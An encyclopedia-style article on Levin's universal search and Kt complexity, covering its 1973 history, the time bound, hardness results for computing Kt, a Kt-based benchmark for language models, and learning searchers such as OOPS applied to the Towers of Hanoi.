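# Levin Search (Universal Search) and Kt Complexity

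## Search problems and how universal search solves them

Universal search, or Levin search, is an algorithm that solves any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and tests their outputs until one passes. The mathematician Leonid Levin published the theorem behind it in 1973. Universal search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered that program yet. The constant doesn't depend on the size of the input, but it is usually enormous, roughly two to the power of the program's length in bits. Much of the later work tries to shrink the constant or to remove the need for a quick check.

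Factoring is an example of a problem whose answers are quick to check. Finding a factor of 8051 takes some searching, but a single division confirms that 83 works, since 8051 = 83 × 97. Pomerance (1996) remarks in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that this lets people use factoring methods that nobody has proved to work in general, because they can easily detect a wrong factor.

In a *search problem*, we are given x and must find some y that passes a fast test. The program that runs the test is called the *verifier*. Many search problems are *inversion problems*, where the task is to find a y with f(y) = x for an easily computed function f. In factoring, f is multiplication.

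Universal search also needs a way of listing programs. A *universal machine* is a single computer that can carry out any program, given as a string of bits, and l(p) stands for the length of the program p. The programs form a *prefix-free code* if none of them is the beginning of another, as with the four strings 0, 10, 110 and 111. For every prefix-free code the *Kraft inequality* holds: the sum of 2^-l(p) over all programs p is at most 1. To see why, toss a coin to write a program bit by bit. The chance of writing p is 2^-l(p), and since no program begins another, a run of tosses can hit only one program first, so the chances cannot add up to more than 1. (For the four strings they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.)

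The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It ignores running time, so a program that runs for a billion years counts the same as one of the same length that finishes at once. Levin's measure Kt accounts for time by minimizing the sum of the program's length and the logarithm of its running time.

### The 1973 paper

Soviet mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s argued about *perebor*, the Russian word for brute-force search. Sergei Yablonsky, a powerful science official, believed his 1959 theorem showed that some problems cannot be solved without it. Andrei Kolmogorov thought this claim was baseless because the proof covered only one type of algorithm. Trakhtenbrot, who witnessed the debate and occasionally took part, recounts it in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984).

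Levin was a student of Kolmogorov, who in 1965 had used a universal algorithm to define the complexity of a single object. According to *Hardness of Search Problems*, a page of Levin's research overview, Levin noticed that the same idea gives a fastest algorithm, up to a constant factor, for any search problem. To sound less abstract, he stated the result for one problem, now known as tiling. The task is to fill a grid with numbers, starting from a given border, so that neighbours obey given rules. He added that every other search problem reduces to tiling, so a fast method for tiling would give a fast method for all of them.

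Kolmogorov thought the optimal algorithm was too abstract and too straightforward to publish, and he was much more interested in the remark about tiling. Levin thought the remark worth publishing only if he could extend it to some popular problem. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls years of "naive attempts" with graph isomorphism and small circuits. Then he got into trouble with the Communist authorities, and friends advised him to publish everything he had while he still could. He and Kolmogorov agreed that Kolmogorov would support the optimal algorithm if Levin also included the universality of several search problems.

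Levin's two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) reached the journal on 7 June 1972. In Theorem 1, Levin states that six problems, including tiling and the satisfiability of logical formulas, are at least as hard as any other search problem. This was the discovery of NP-completeness, which Stephen Cook made independently in the West. Theorem 2 is the universal search result. It states that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to multiplication by a constant and the addition of a value "comparable to the length of x", where x is the input. Levin calls two functions comparable if adding 2 to either one and raising the result to some fixed power always gives a value at least as large as the other. The additive term is therefore at most polynomial in the length of the input. Levin also uses this term to define search problems, requiring that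 the solution y have a length comparable to that of x and that the verifier run in comparable time.

The paper does not describe the algorithm and, according to the blog post *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), contains "not a single proof". Trakhtenbrot thinks this is one reason Theorem 2 got less attention than it deserved, the other being the excitement over Theorem 1. Trakhtenbrot's group in Novosibirsk never saw Levin's algorithm, so Vladimir Sazonov worked out his own and published it in 1980. *The New AI*, a much later survey, says only that universal search "may be the algorithm" Levin meant. Levin's own article *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026), which first appeared in 1984, settles most of the doubt. It describes a search through candidate answers in increasing order of Kt, which amounts to the schedule set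 out below, and mentions that Leonard Adleman had related ideas.

Computational Complexity's *The Levin Translation* (2024) offers a clean English translation of *Universal Sequential Search Problems* by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and an expanded copy with proofs. Readers looking for the original could mistake these proofs for Levin's, but Claude wrote them and described them as educated guesses. The proof of Theorem 2 uses a faulty schedule in which each program's allowance shrinks from round to round.

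### The algorithm and its bound

Suppose two algorithms solve a problem, and nobody knows which is faster on a given input. Running both at half speed until one finds a solution takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces universal search as the extension of this method from two algorithms to all of them.

A search over infinitely many programs cannot give them all equal shares of the time. It could instead run one step of the first program, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on. Under this schedule, a program that needs t steps finishes only after about t rounds, when the search has taken about t²/2 steps in all. Chen and Flum, in *On Optimal Inverters*, use it to prove a weaker form of Levin's theorem, in which the search time may be polynomial in the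 best time. To lose only a constant factor, the search must give each program a fixed fraction of the total time, and the fractions must sum to at most 1. The fractions 2^-l(p) meet this condition by the Kraft inequality.

In full, given an input x, universal search works as follows.

1. Set i = 1.
2. Take every program p with l(p) at most i and run it from its beginning on x for 2^(i − l(p)) steps. If p prints some y, run the verifier on y within the same allowance.
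3. If a y passes, print it and stop.
4. Otherwise raise i by 1 and go back to step 2.

A program of length i gets one step in phase i, two steps in the next phase, then four, and so on. The search restarts every program in each phase, so the machine does not have to store a growing number of unfinished computations. This repeats earlier work, but each phase allows twice as many steps as the one before, so all the earlier phases together allow fewer steps than the current one.

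The bound takes only a few lines. Phase i costs at most the sum of 2^(i − l(p)) over the programs, and by the Kraft inequality that is at most 2^i steps. Now let p be any program that solves the problem for this x, let l be its length, and let t be the number of steps it needs, checking included. It succeeds as soon as 2^(i − l) is at least t, so at the latest in phase

i = l + ⌈log₂ t⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. All phases up to that one cost at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i, which is less than 2 · 2^i. Rounding up adds less than 1 to the exponent, so 2^i is less than 2 · 2^l · t. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

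4 · 2^l · t

steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the same argument, credits it to Ray Solomonoff, and arrives at 2 in place of 4 because it ignores the rounding.

The factor 4 · 2^l depends on p but not on x. The bound holds even if p is not known in advance and no one has proved that it works. Because the bound holds for each x separately, p only has to work on that input, and we can apply the bound using whichever program minimizes 2^l · t for that x.

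The bound also accounts for the additive term in Theorem 2. The time t is the sum of the time p takes to find y and the time the verifier takes to approve it. Multiplying the first part by 4 · 2^l gives the running time that the theorem calls "optimal up to a constant". Multiplying the second part by the same constant gives the additive term, which is polynomial in the length of x because the verifier in a search problem runs in polynomial time by definition.

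The count assumes that simulating one step of a program takes one step and that switching between programs takes none. A constant overhead per step would only change the 4 to a larger number, but the overhead is greater on some machines. Chen and Flum allow for a quadratic slowdown on Turing machines with several tapes. This may be why Levin stated Theorem 2 for Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines, a more flexible model whose memory is a graph.

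Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe an even simpler schedule in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity. It runs a list of programs one step at a time in the order 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 and so on, so that the first program gets every second step, the second gets every second step of what remains, and the third gets every second step of what then remains. Hutter (2002) reports in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that if the program at place k needs t steps, including checking, this schedule takes at most 2^k · t + 2^(k−1) steps. The exponent is now the program's place in the list instead of its length, and places grow much faster than lengths. By Hutter's rough relation between the two, a 14-bit program stands at place 128 or later, so it would run slower by a factor of 2^128 or more instead of 2^14.

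Li and Vitányi concluded that the simple schedule is worse in the long run. Hutter disagrees because the phased search is itself a program with a fixed place in the list. The simple schedule therefore runs it at regular intervals and is at most a constant factor slower. But that constant is also large, and Hutter still recommends using the phased search.

### Finding a factor of 8051

Pomerance was given this problem in a high-school mathematics contest around 1960, with five minutes to solve it and no calculator. That was enough time for trial division, which tries possible divisors one after another, up to about 90 in this case. But Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick and returned to trial division too late to solve the problem. The trick was Fermat's method, which is to write the number as a difference of two squares. Since 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², it equals (90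 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

Universal search uses a fixed rule to divide its time between the slow method and the clever one. The lengths and step counts in the table below are invented for illustration. The third program prints 83 without calculating anything.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps needed, with check | Steps allowed in phase 19 | Succeeds in phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 10 | 1,000 | 512 | 20 |
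| Fermat's method | 14 | 20 | 32 | 19 |
| Print 83 | 22 | 8 | none | 25 |

Fermat's method finds the factors first. It gets 16 steps in phase 18, which is too few, and 32 in phase 19, which is enough. By then the search has used fewer than 2^20 steps, or about a million, whereas trial division on its own would have needed a thousand. Universal search is therefore far slower than trial division on a small number like this one. This is consistent with the bound, which allows up to 4 · 2^14 · 20 = 1,310,720 steps.

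In the phase schedule, adding one bit to a program's length delays it as much as doubling its running time. Fermat's method is 4 bits longer than trial division, which is equivalent to a 16-fold slowdown, but it makes up for this by being 50 times faster here. For 8052, trial division finds the factor 2 immediately, and if that takes 8 steps, it succeeds in phase 13, before the search has spent 2^14 steps. Pomerance notes that most numbers have a small factor, while only a few have a divisor close to their square root. Trial division would therefore win on most inputs, but universal search doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which kind of number it has been given.

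A program like the third exists for every solvable input, though it looks like cheating. Its weakness is that it must contain the answer. For a 100-digit factor, the program is more than 330 bits long, which means a slowdown of more than 2^330.

### Hard cases for the guarantee

Universal search needs a verifier because nearly all programs print nonsense or run forever, and only a test can distinguish a wrong answer from a right one. A slow test makes the search slow, because t includes the checking time and is multiplied by the constant. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n × n matrices. If the verifier checks a proposed product by multiplying the matrices again, the search takes at least as long as the verifier's multiplication method, even if a faster program exists. Hutter's own algorithm is aimed at such problems and replaces the check with a search for proofs. Universal search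 can be adapted to optimisation under a time limit, but not to learning from rewards in an unknown environment. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) adapts Levin's guarantee to language models, but still assumes that something can verify a solution or compute its reward, and acknowledges that this is narrow.

Universal search runs forever on an input that has no solution. For example, 8053 is prime, so a search for a nontrivial factor goes from phase to phase without any output passing the check. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only those x for which a suitable y exists. In 1984 Trakhtenbrot listed as an open question whether some algorithm is optimal both for inputs with a solution and for inputs without one. If there is a reliable method of recognising inputs without a solution, even a slow one, one can run it alongside universal search and stop both when it finds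 that there is no solution. For 8053, trial division would work, since it ends after testing every candidate up to the square root. Running both methods slows the search on inputs with a solution by at most another constant factor.

In the satisfiability problem, the input is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false, and the task is to find an assignment of truth values that makes the formula true. Checking an assignment is quick. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program decides in polynomial time, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, so P = NP exactly when some program can do it in polynomial time.

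Suppose that P = NP, and let B be a polynomial-time program that decides whether a formula is satisfiable. A short loop can use B to find a satisfying assignment for any satisfiable formula. The loop sets the first variable to true and uses B to check whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. If it isn't, the loop changes the variable to false. It then does the same for each of the other variables, calling B once per variable. Together, the loop and B form a polynomial-time program of some fixed length l, so universal search finds satisfying assignments in at most 4 · 2^l times that program's polynomial time bound. We can write universal search without knowing B, so if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time method for finding satisfying assignments, though its constant factor may be too large for practical use.

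Universal search cannot by itself report that a formula has no satisfying assignment, because it keeps running on such a formula. If it always succeeds on satisfiable formulas of length n within q(n) steps, for some polynomial q, then one can stop it after q(n) steps and answer "unsatisfiable". This also proves the converse, that if universal search runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas, then P = NP. Chen and Flum credit the equivalence to Yuri Gurevich. But to set the cut-off one must know q, which depends on the length and speed of a program that may be unknown.

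Universal search is optimal among programs that find a satisfying assignment, but Chen and Flum point out that a program that only reports "satisfiable" may be much faster. Suppose a yes-or-no problem has short, easily checked proofs for both answers, but no polynomial-time program can decide it. The existence of such problems is an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. For each instance, we can write a formula which says that there is a short proof of "yes" or a short proof of "no". One of the two always exists, so the formula is always satisfiable, and a program that recognises formulas of this form can quickly report that it is satisfiable. A satisfying assignment, however, contains one of the two proofs and so answers the instance. Universal search has to produce such an assignment, which it cannot do in polynomial time on all of these formulas.

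## Kt complexity and the size of the constant factor

The logarithm of the bound 4 · 2^l · t on universal search is the sum l + log₂ t, plus 2 for the factor 4. The Kt complexity of a string x is the smallest value that this sum can take:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t : the program p prints x in t steps }.

In the conditional version, Kt(x|y), the programs can also read y. Levin defined both versions in the 1984 article, using natural logarithms. In his units a binary program of n digits has length n · ln 2, so his values are about 0.69 times those in bits, and powers of e replace powers of 2. A Kt value of 20 bits is about 13.9 in his units, and either figure corresponds to a search of about a million steps.

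### Kt as the logarithm of search time

Let x be the input to a search problem and y a solution, and let the running time t include the verifier's time, as Levin does in his later talk. Universal search then finds y by phase Kt(y|x), rounded up, in fewer than 4 · 2^Kt(y|x) steps. For Fermat's method on 8051, program length plus log₂ t is 14 + log₂ 20 ≈ 18.3, so the search finds a solution by phase 19.

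The search also cannot finish much sooner than this. On any universal machine, some short program loops forever. If its length is c, it runs for 2^(i − c) steps in every phase i from c onwards. Let k be the lowest value of Kt(y|x) among all solutions y. No solution appears before phase k, so by the time one does, the looping program alone has run for at least 2^(k − 1 − c) steps. The search time is therefore within a constant factor of 2^k.

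Kt gives each problem instance its own difficulty. Complexity theory usually measures how the time to solve a class of problems grows with input size, but Kt can measure how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in particular. The easiest proof to find need not be the shortest, since a short proof may have a high Kt.

With no input, phase n of the search prints every x with Kt(x) at most n, in at most 2^n steps. Levin states that, within a constant factor, Kt is the smallest measure that allows such a listing. To see where the factor comes from, suppose f is another measure and some procedure lists all strings with f(x) = n in 2^n steps. The list has at most 2^n entries, so a program can print x if it contains the procedure, the number n, and the position of x in the list. The position takes at most n bits, and the running time of about 2^n steps adds about n more, so Kt(x)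 is at most about 2n. No measure of this kind can therefore be much smaller than half of Kt. Levin adds that counting only what is needed to produce a set containing x, without the bits for the position of x, gives the asymptotically smallest measure.

### Kt, K and K^t

Kt is easily confused with two other measures. K(x) counts only program length and is never larger than Kt(x). K^t(x), with a superscript t, is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a fixed time limit, such as n² steps for a string of n bits. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005) note in *Power from Random Strings* that the fixed limit makes K^t more sensitive to the choice of universal machine. A slower machine can push a program over the limit and so disqualify it, whereas in Kt it only adds the logarithm of the slowdown.

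A string's K can be much smaller than its Kt. There are at most 2^(n−1) programs shorter than n bits in a prefix-free code, so at least half of the 2^n strings of length n have K, and therefore also Kt, of at least n. Let z be the alphabetically first n-bit string with Kt(z) at least n. A short program can find z by listing every string with Kt below n and printing the first n-bit string not on the list. Apart from a fixed piece of code, the program only has to contain n, so K(z) is about log₂ n.

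Kt(z), however, is at least n by definition, so the short program must be slow. If n is 1,000 and the program has 300 bits, it runs for at least 2^700 steps. With a time limit of n² steps, K^t(z) is at least n − 2 log₂ n, because any shorter program that met the limit would make Kt(z) less than n. With a limit of 2^(2n) steps, the exhaustive search finishes in time once n is large enough, and K^t(z) falls to about log₂ n.

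The same construction proves that no program can compute K. Oliveira gives the argument in *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity*. If K were computable, a program could go through the n-bit strings and print the first one with K at least n. For large n this program would be shorter than n bits, a contradiction. The contradiction doesn't arise for Kt, because the time spent going through the strings counts towards the total. Kt is computable in exponential time. A program that contains the n-bit string x shows that Kt(x) is at most n plus a term of order log n, so it is enough to run the phases up to that number.

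### How large the constant is

The constant factor in universal search comes from the length term of Kt, so each wasted bit in a program doubles the search time. Changing the universal machine can also add bits. Levin's 1984 article says that there is an optimal machine, whose Kt exceeds that of any other machine by at most an additive constant. This constant is roughly the length of an interpreter that lets the optimal machine run the other machine's code. Adding a constant to Kt multiplies the search time, so a 100-byte interpreter, which has 800 bits, could slow the search by a factor of 2^800.

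Levin nevertheless thinks the constants may be modest. In the talk on Fermat's Theorem, he says the theory of optimal search ignores constant factors completely, which makes it tempting to assume they are enormous. He argues against this by pointing out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet prove deep theorems and design nuclear weapons. Evolution cannot have trained our ancestors on such problems, so he infers that people have some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. To do as well, universal search would need a very "pure" universal machine, on which good ideas have short programs. Levin suspects that brains contain something like this, since people largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, but he calls this just a feeling.

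I would not put much weight on the argument, because much of a mathematician's skill comes from training and other people's work. A method that is short for someone who already knows algebraic geometry may be very long on a machine that starts with nothing. The constant therefore depends on what the searcher knows at the start, and learning from earlier tasks is one way to shorten the programs.

Levin also posed a precise question about the constant factor, which he left open. A search problem is *complete* if every other search problem reduces to it. One example is 3-colouring, which means giving each point of a network one of three colours so that no two connected points match. Universal search stays within a constant factor of every competitor on these problems, but the constant may differ for each competitor. Levin asks whether any complete problem has a "perfect" algorithm, one that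 no competitor can beat tenfold on infinitely many inputs. The number ten is arbitrary, but the definition of time matters, because one can fake a speed-up by using a larger alphabet, so that each step does more work, or by leaving out the final check of the answer.

In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) asks whether the slowdown against a program for the satisfiability problem could be polynomial in the program's length instead of exponential. An exponential slowdown is a problem even for tiny programs, since 10 bytes are 80 bits and 2^80 is about 10^24. Trevisan proves that a polynomial slowdown is possible only if P = NP, which looks at first like a negative answer.

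To prove this, suppose S is a search algorithm with polynomial slowdown, and let φ be any satisfiable formula. Some program contains a satisfying assignment for φ, prints it when the input is φ, and does a slow exhaustive search on every other input. This program's length and its running time on φ are both proportional to the length of φ. S is slower than this program by only a polynomial factor, so S solves φ in polynomial time. This holds for every satisfiable φ, so P = NP. The converse holds because P = NP would give a fast search algorithm for satisfiability.

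If P ≠ NP, Trevisan's theorem rules out a universal search with a mild slowdown against every program on every input. It does not settle Levin's question, because Levin's perfect algorithm may lose to each competitor on finitely many inputs. Each program in Trevisan's proof is fast on only one formula, so an algorithm could lose to every one of these programs on that program's own formula and still be perfect.

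Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, obtains a different kind of lower bound. It applies to searches for a program that generates a given sequence, when the only information available about a candidate is its score, which measures how much of the sequence it reproduces. In one family of problems, there are k unknown binary choices, and every combination except the right one scores zero. A search by score then needs at least (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, but each right choice can be calculated from the sequence itself with a few arithmetic operations. Under further conditions, Silva proves that each bit of structure built into such a search removes at most one bit of search.

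Silva counts Levin search among these methods, which is right when the search runs candidate programs without input and compares their outputs with the sequence. The exponential time here comes from not giving the programs the data. If they receive the sequence as input, one of them is the arithmetic shortcut, and Levin search finds the answer with a slowdown, due to finding the shortcut, that does not grow with k.

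### How hard Kt is to compute

Kolmogorov thought that the search for short, fast programs might be a better candidate than tiling for proving that search problems take exponential time. This problem lies between tiling, which may be too general, and factoring, which may be too narrow. Levin reports the suggestion and still agrees with it.

The modern version is the *minimum Kt problem* (MKtP), the problem of deciding whether Kt(x) is at most k, given a string x and a number k. Running the phases of universal search solves it in exponential time, so MKtP belongs to EXP, the class of problems that a program can decide in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Some problems in EXP are known to be unsolvable in polynomial time, and the main open question about Kt is whether MKtP is one of them.

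Allender and colleagues studied the set of strings whose Kt is at least half their length. Some problems in EXP cannot be translated, in polynomial time, into a single question about this set. If all of them could be, it would follow that MKtP is not in P. But they prove two weaker statements. First, every problem in EXP can be solved by polynomial-size circuits that ask many questions about the set, all chosen before any is answered. The circuit may differ for each input length, and the theorem gives no fast way to build it. Second, every problem in EXP can be solved by a polynomial-time program that can guess and ask questions about the set. If MKtP were in P, the program could answer the questions itself, and EXP would equal NP. Few people expect EXP to equal NP, but nobody has ruled it out.

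There is more evidence that MKtP is hard. It is not in P if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Oliveira defines a randomized version of Kt, called rKt, in which the program may toss coins and must print x with probability at least 2/3. He proves that no randomized algorithm can decide the corresponding problem for rKt in time n^(polylog n), which is slightly more than polynomial. Surprisingly, the proof does not carry over to Kt, even though rKt and Kt differ by at most a constant factor under a common assumption about circuits.

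The time term that makes Kt computable also blocks a simple proof that MKtP has no fast algorithm. The proof would suppose that such an algorithm exists and use it to search for a string of high Kt. If the search were quick, its output would have a short, fast program and therefore low Kt, a contradiction. But Brandt (2024), in slides for *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that going through all strings of length n takes more than 2^n steps. By the time the search finds a suitable string, the logarithm of the running time is too large to imply that the string has low Kt, so there is no contradiction.

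Brandt avoids this problem by searching only part of the tree of binary strings. The search adds a digit when the current string has high Kt and moves to the next branch when it does not. It can always continue because every prefix of Chaitin's constant Ω, the probability that a random program halts, has high complexity. Brandt uses this search to prove that no deterministic algorithm solves MKtP in linear time. The bound rises to n² on random-access machines that can simulate one another with only a constant-factor slowdown. These results are unconditional, but they fall far short of ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm.

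The survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, October 2026) calls proving that MKtP is not in P "a longstanding open problem". *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published the same week, seems to contradict this. Its theorem would put MKtP outside a class larger than P, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that a program can check in time n^(polylog n).

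But the theorem assumes *symmetry of information*, the rule that, up to a small error, describing two strings together takes as many bits as describing the first and then describing the second given the first. K obeys this rule, but Kt is known to violate it. The theorem needs the rule to hold for a version of Kt in which programs may guess. The same paper gives strong evidence that the rule fails there too, since otherwise many complexity classes that researchers believe to be different would be equal. The two papers' results are therefore consistent, and the question was open as of October 2026. Goldberg and colleagues prove unconditionally that either MKtP lies outside the larger class or a related problem about guessing programs is hard. They also prove an exponential lower bound for the guessing version of Kt on its own.

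According to the survey *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), Shuichi Hirahara proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the fixed-time measure K^t when the time limit t grows faster than every polynomial. No such result was known for a fixed polynomial limit.

### Kt as a scale for testing AI models

Kt is a natural measure of a puzzle's difficulty if one can choose a sensible universal machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the machine. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published an earlier test in 1998 in which people continued letter sequences, with difficulty based on the shortest program in a minimal computer language. That language has no built-in concept of weekdays or chemical elements, so a sequence built from them would need a very long program. On a language model, the program is an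 English prompt, which can express these ideas in a few words.

The definition keeps the form of Kt but changes both terms. Let s be the correct continuation of a sequence and t the part already shown. The difficulty of s given t is the minimum, over all prompts p that make the model produce s from t, of

c(p|t) + log₂ τ.

Here τ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes, including its written reasoning. The term c(p|t) is the sum of −log₂ P over the tokens of the prompt, where P is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. A predictable prompt therefore adds few bits even if it is long. If the model continues the sequence correctly without a prompt, c(p|t) is zero and only the time term remains.

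Searching through all prompts is impossible, so another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, generated sequences and searched for low-complexity descriptions of them. One example is the first letters of the chemical symbols: H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O... Hernández-Orallo discarded a sequence if another rule of similar complexity fitted the visible terms but gave a different continuation. The reference model also had to produce the right continuation from at least one prompt. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference, 51 of the 151 sequences passed every filter.

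Twelve models then had to supply the next five terms, and an answer counted as a success only if all five were correct. The models were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5-nano, four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1), four Gemini Flash models of different sizes, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across all twelve, the rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79, so the models failed more often on sequences with a higher Kt. But the prompt's description length alone, without the time term, gave −0.78. The experiment therefore supports description length as a measure of difficulty but provides almost no evidence on whether adding the logarithm of time improves it.

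The test is meant to leave room above the best current models. GPT-5.6-sol was the strongest of the twelve, and its fitted success rate fell below one third at 190 bits, while the hardest sequence had 380. That leaves a range of about 190 bits for stronger models, though with few sequences in it. The range depends heavily on the reference model:

| Reference model | Sequences that passed | Hardest sequence | GPT-5.6-sol falls below one third at |
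|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 bits | 190 bits |
| Phi-4-14B-reasoning | 38 | 187 bits | 178 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 bits | 283 bits |

The range shrinks to 9 bits with Phi-4 and disappears with Qwen3-8B, where the fitted curve reaches one third only beyond the hardest sequence. Hernández-Orallo explains that many prompts that give low difficulty values on the 14B model fail on the 8B model, so with the smaller model the same sequence gets a higher value or cannot be certified at all. The values are also upper bounds, because Gemini may have missed a prompt that gives a lower one. Each extra bit doubles the time of a blind search through prompts, but the models that took the test do not search blindly, so a sequence at 380 bits need not be 2^190 times harder for them than one at 190.

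## Searchers that learn from earlier tasks

Universal search gives each program a fixed share of time, whatever the problem, so solving earlier problems doesn't make it faster on later ones. A searcher can learn from earlier tasks by giving larger shares to programs that resemble past solutions, so that they finish sooner.

Each program p's share of the search time can be any positive probability P(p), not just 2^-l(p), as long as the probabilities sum to at most 1. The rule that assigns these probabilities is the searcher's *bias*. The phase schedule and its proof still work with P(p) in place of 2^-l(p), so if p solves the problem in t steps, the search takes fewer than 4t / P(p) steps. The slowdown is about 1/P(p), so a searcher learns by raising P for the programs that future tasks will need.

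Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, turns this into a standard for judging searchers. Let t(p) be the time needed to create, run and test p. A searcher is *n-bias-optimal* if, for every time limit T_max, it solves within T_max steps any problem that has a solution p with

t(p) ≤ P(p) · T_max / n.

For n = 1, a searcher is called *bias-optimal*, which means that no candidate gets more than its probability times the total time. The standard concerns only how well a searcher uses its bias, so a searcher with a terrible bias can be bias-optimal and still useless.

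### Raising the probability of past solutions

Solomonoff saw in the 1980s that experience can shorten useful programs. As *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* explains, a searcher can reuse parts of old solutions even on a new kind of task. If it gives a common subroutine a short name, every later program that uses it becomes shorter and so quicker to find.

In the 1990s Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering built a searcher based on related ideas, called *adaptive Levin search*. When it finds a program that solves the current task, it uses a fixed learning rate to raise that program's probability and lower the probabilities of the alternatives. The next search uses the updated probabilities. A restricted version solved tasks where an agent sees only part of its surroundings and where the usual reinforcement learning methods failed.

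Learning can slow later searches, because the probabilities must still sum to at most 1. Suppose learning from the first solution lowers another program's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000. If the second task needs that program, the search takes ten times as long as it would have without learning. The method does not limit this slowdown, because the learning rate is a guess. It also cannot improve its own rule for changing the probabilities.

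### OOPS

Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, to avoid both problems. It stores old solutions as code that later programs can use. It builds each program while running it, adding the next instruction only when execution moves past the last existing one. To find a single program that solves a sequence of tasks, OOPS handles task n as follows.

1. Set the time limit T to 2.
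2. Spend at most T/2 on programs that begin with the most recent solution, and test them on task n only.
3. Spend at most T/2 on fresh programs, and test them on all tasks from 1 to n.
4. If neither search succeeds, double T and go back to step 2.
5. Once a program succeeds, freeze it and move on to the next task. Later programs can read, call or copy frozen code and edit the copy, but they cannot change the original.

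Within each half, programs get time in proportion to their probabilities, as in universal search.

Step 2 can skip the earlier tasks because extending the frozen code cannot change how it behaves on them. On each of those tasks, the code reaches a solution before execution moves past its last instruction, so the added instructions never run.

Freezing code also does not lower the probability of any program that already worked. A program that calls "solution 2" stops with an error until OOPS has stored a second solution, and then runs with the same probability as before. Old solutions can therefore help without the risk that adaptive Levin search takes. Schmidhuber estimates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal. It loses a factor of 2 by dividing the time between extensions and fresh programs, another by doubling the time limit, and a third by undoing each program's changes to memory before the next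 one runs. Rounding can add one more factor of 2.

A program can also change the search for its own continuation. The probabilities of the next instruction are stored in memory that the running program can overwrite, so a few opening instructions can make some continuations far more likely than others. OOPS undoes the change when it moves on to another opening. It searches for useful openings the same way it searches for any other code, so it needs no separate method for learning how to search.

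OOPS needs a good sequence of tasks. Given a single hard problem, it doesn't freeze partial results, and a badly chosen sequence can take longer to solve than the final task alone. As the store grows, the useful pieces become harder to find. Because OOPS must undo the effects of failed programs, it suits simulations better than physical robots.

### Learning to solve the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The task is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. Planning programs that searched through sequences of moves tended to fail above 15 disks. But a short recursive program can generate the moves for any n. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest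 disk to the third peg, then moves the others onto it.

The programming language had 73 basic instructions. OOPS first had to solve 30 easier tasks, in which a program reads n and writes n ones followed by n twos. It solved the first five by repeatedly extending one clumsy program. For the sixth, it found a new recursive program sooner than it would have found another extension, and the new program worked for every n. The 30 tasks took about 0.3 days on a 1.5 GHz personal computer.

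OOPS then worked on the Towers of Hanoi. After about three days, while working on three disks, it found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. It reused this program for all the remaining tasks up to 30 disks, and the whole run took about four days.

The solver has ten instructions, and the first three use what OOPS had learned. They push the number 3, subtract 1, and then boost every instruction that occurs in frozen program number 2, the solver for the ones and twos. A boost adds 73 to an instruction's weight, which is otherwise 1, and an instruction's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Four of the remaining seven instructions, the ones that define and call a recursive procedure, rise from a probability of 1/511 to 74/876, which makes each about 43 times as likely. The first three instructions together have a probability of only about 1 in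 330, and the boost makes the other three instructions somewhat less likely. Even so, the full solver had a probability of 9.3 × 10^-11, whereas its seven essential instructions would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^-14 without the earlier training. Schmidhuber estimates that the search would then have taken several years. He puts the speed-up at about 1,000, though the ratio of the two probabilities is closer to 2,000.

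This success also depended on help from Schmidhuber, which he openly reports. He gave the puzzle's own instructions low numbers that short programs can produce, and boosted six instructions by hand before the Hanoi tasks. All three instructions of the opening were among the six. By the same arithmetic, without any boosts by hand, even the shortest opening that boosts program 2 would have made the solver about 50 times less likely than leaving the opening out, so the training on ones and twos would not have helped by this route.

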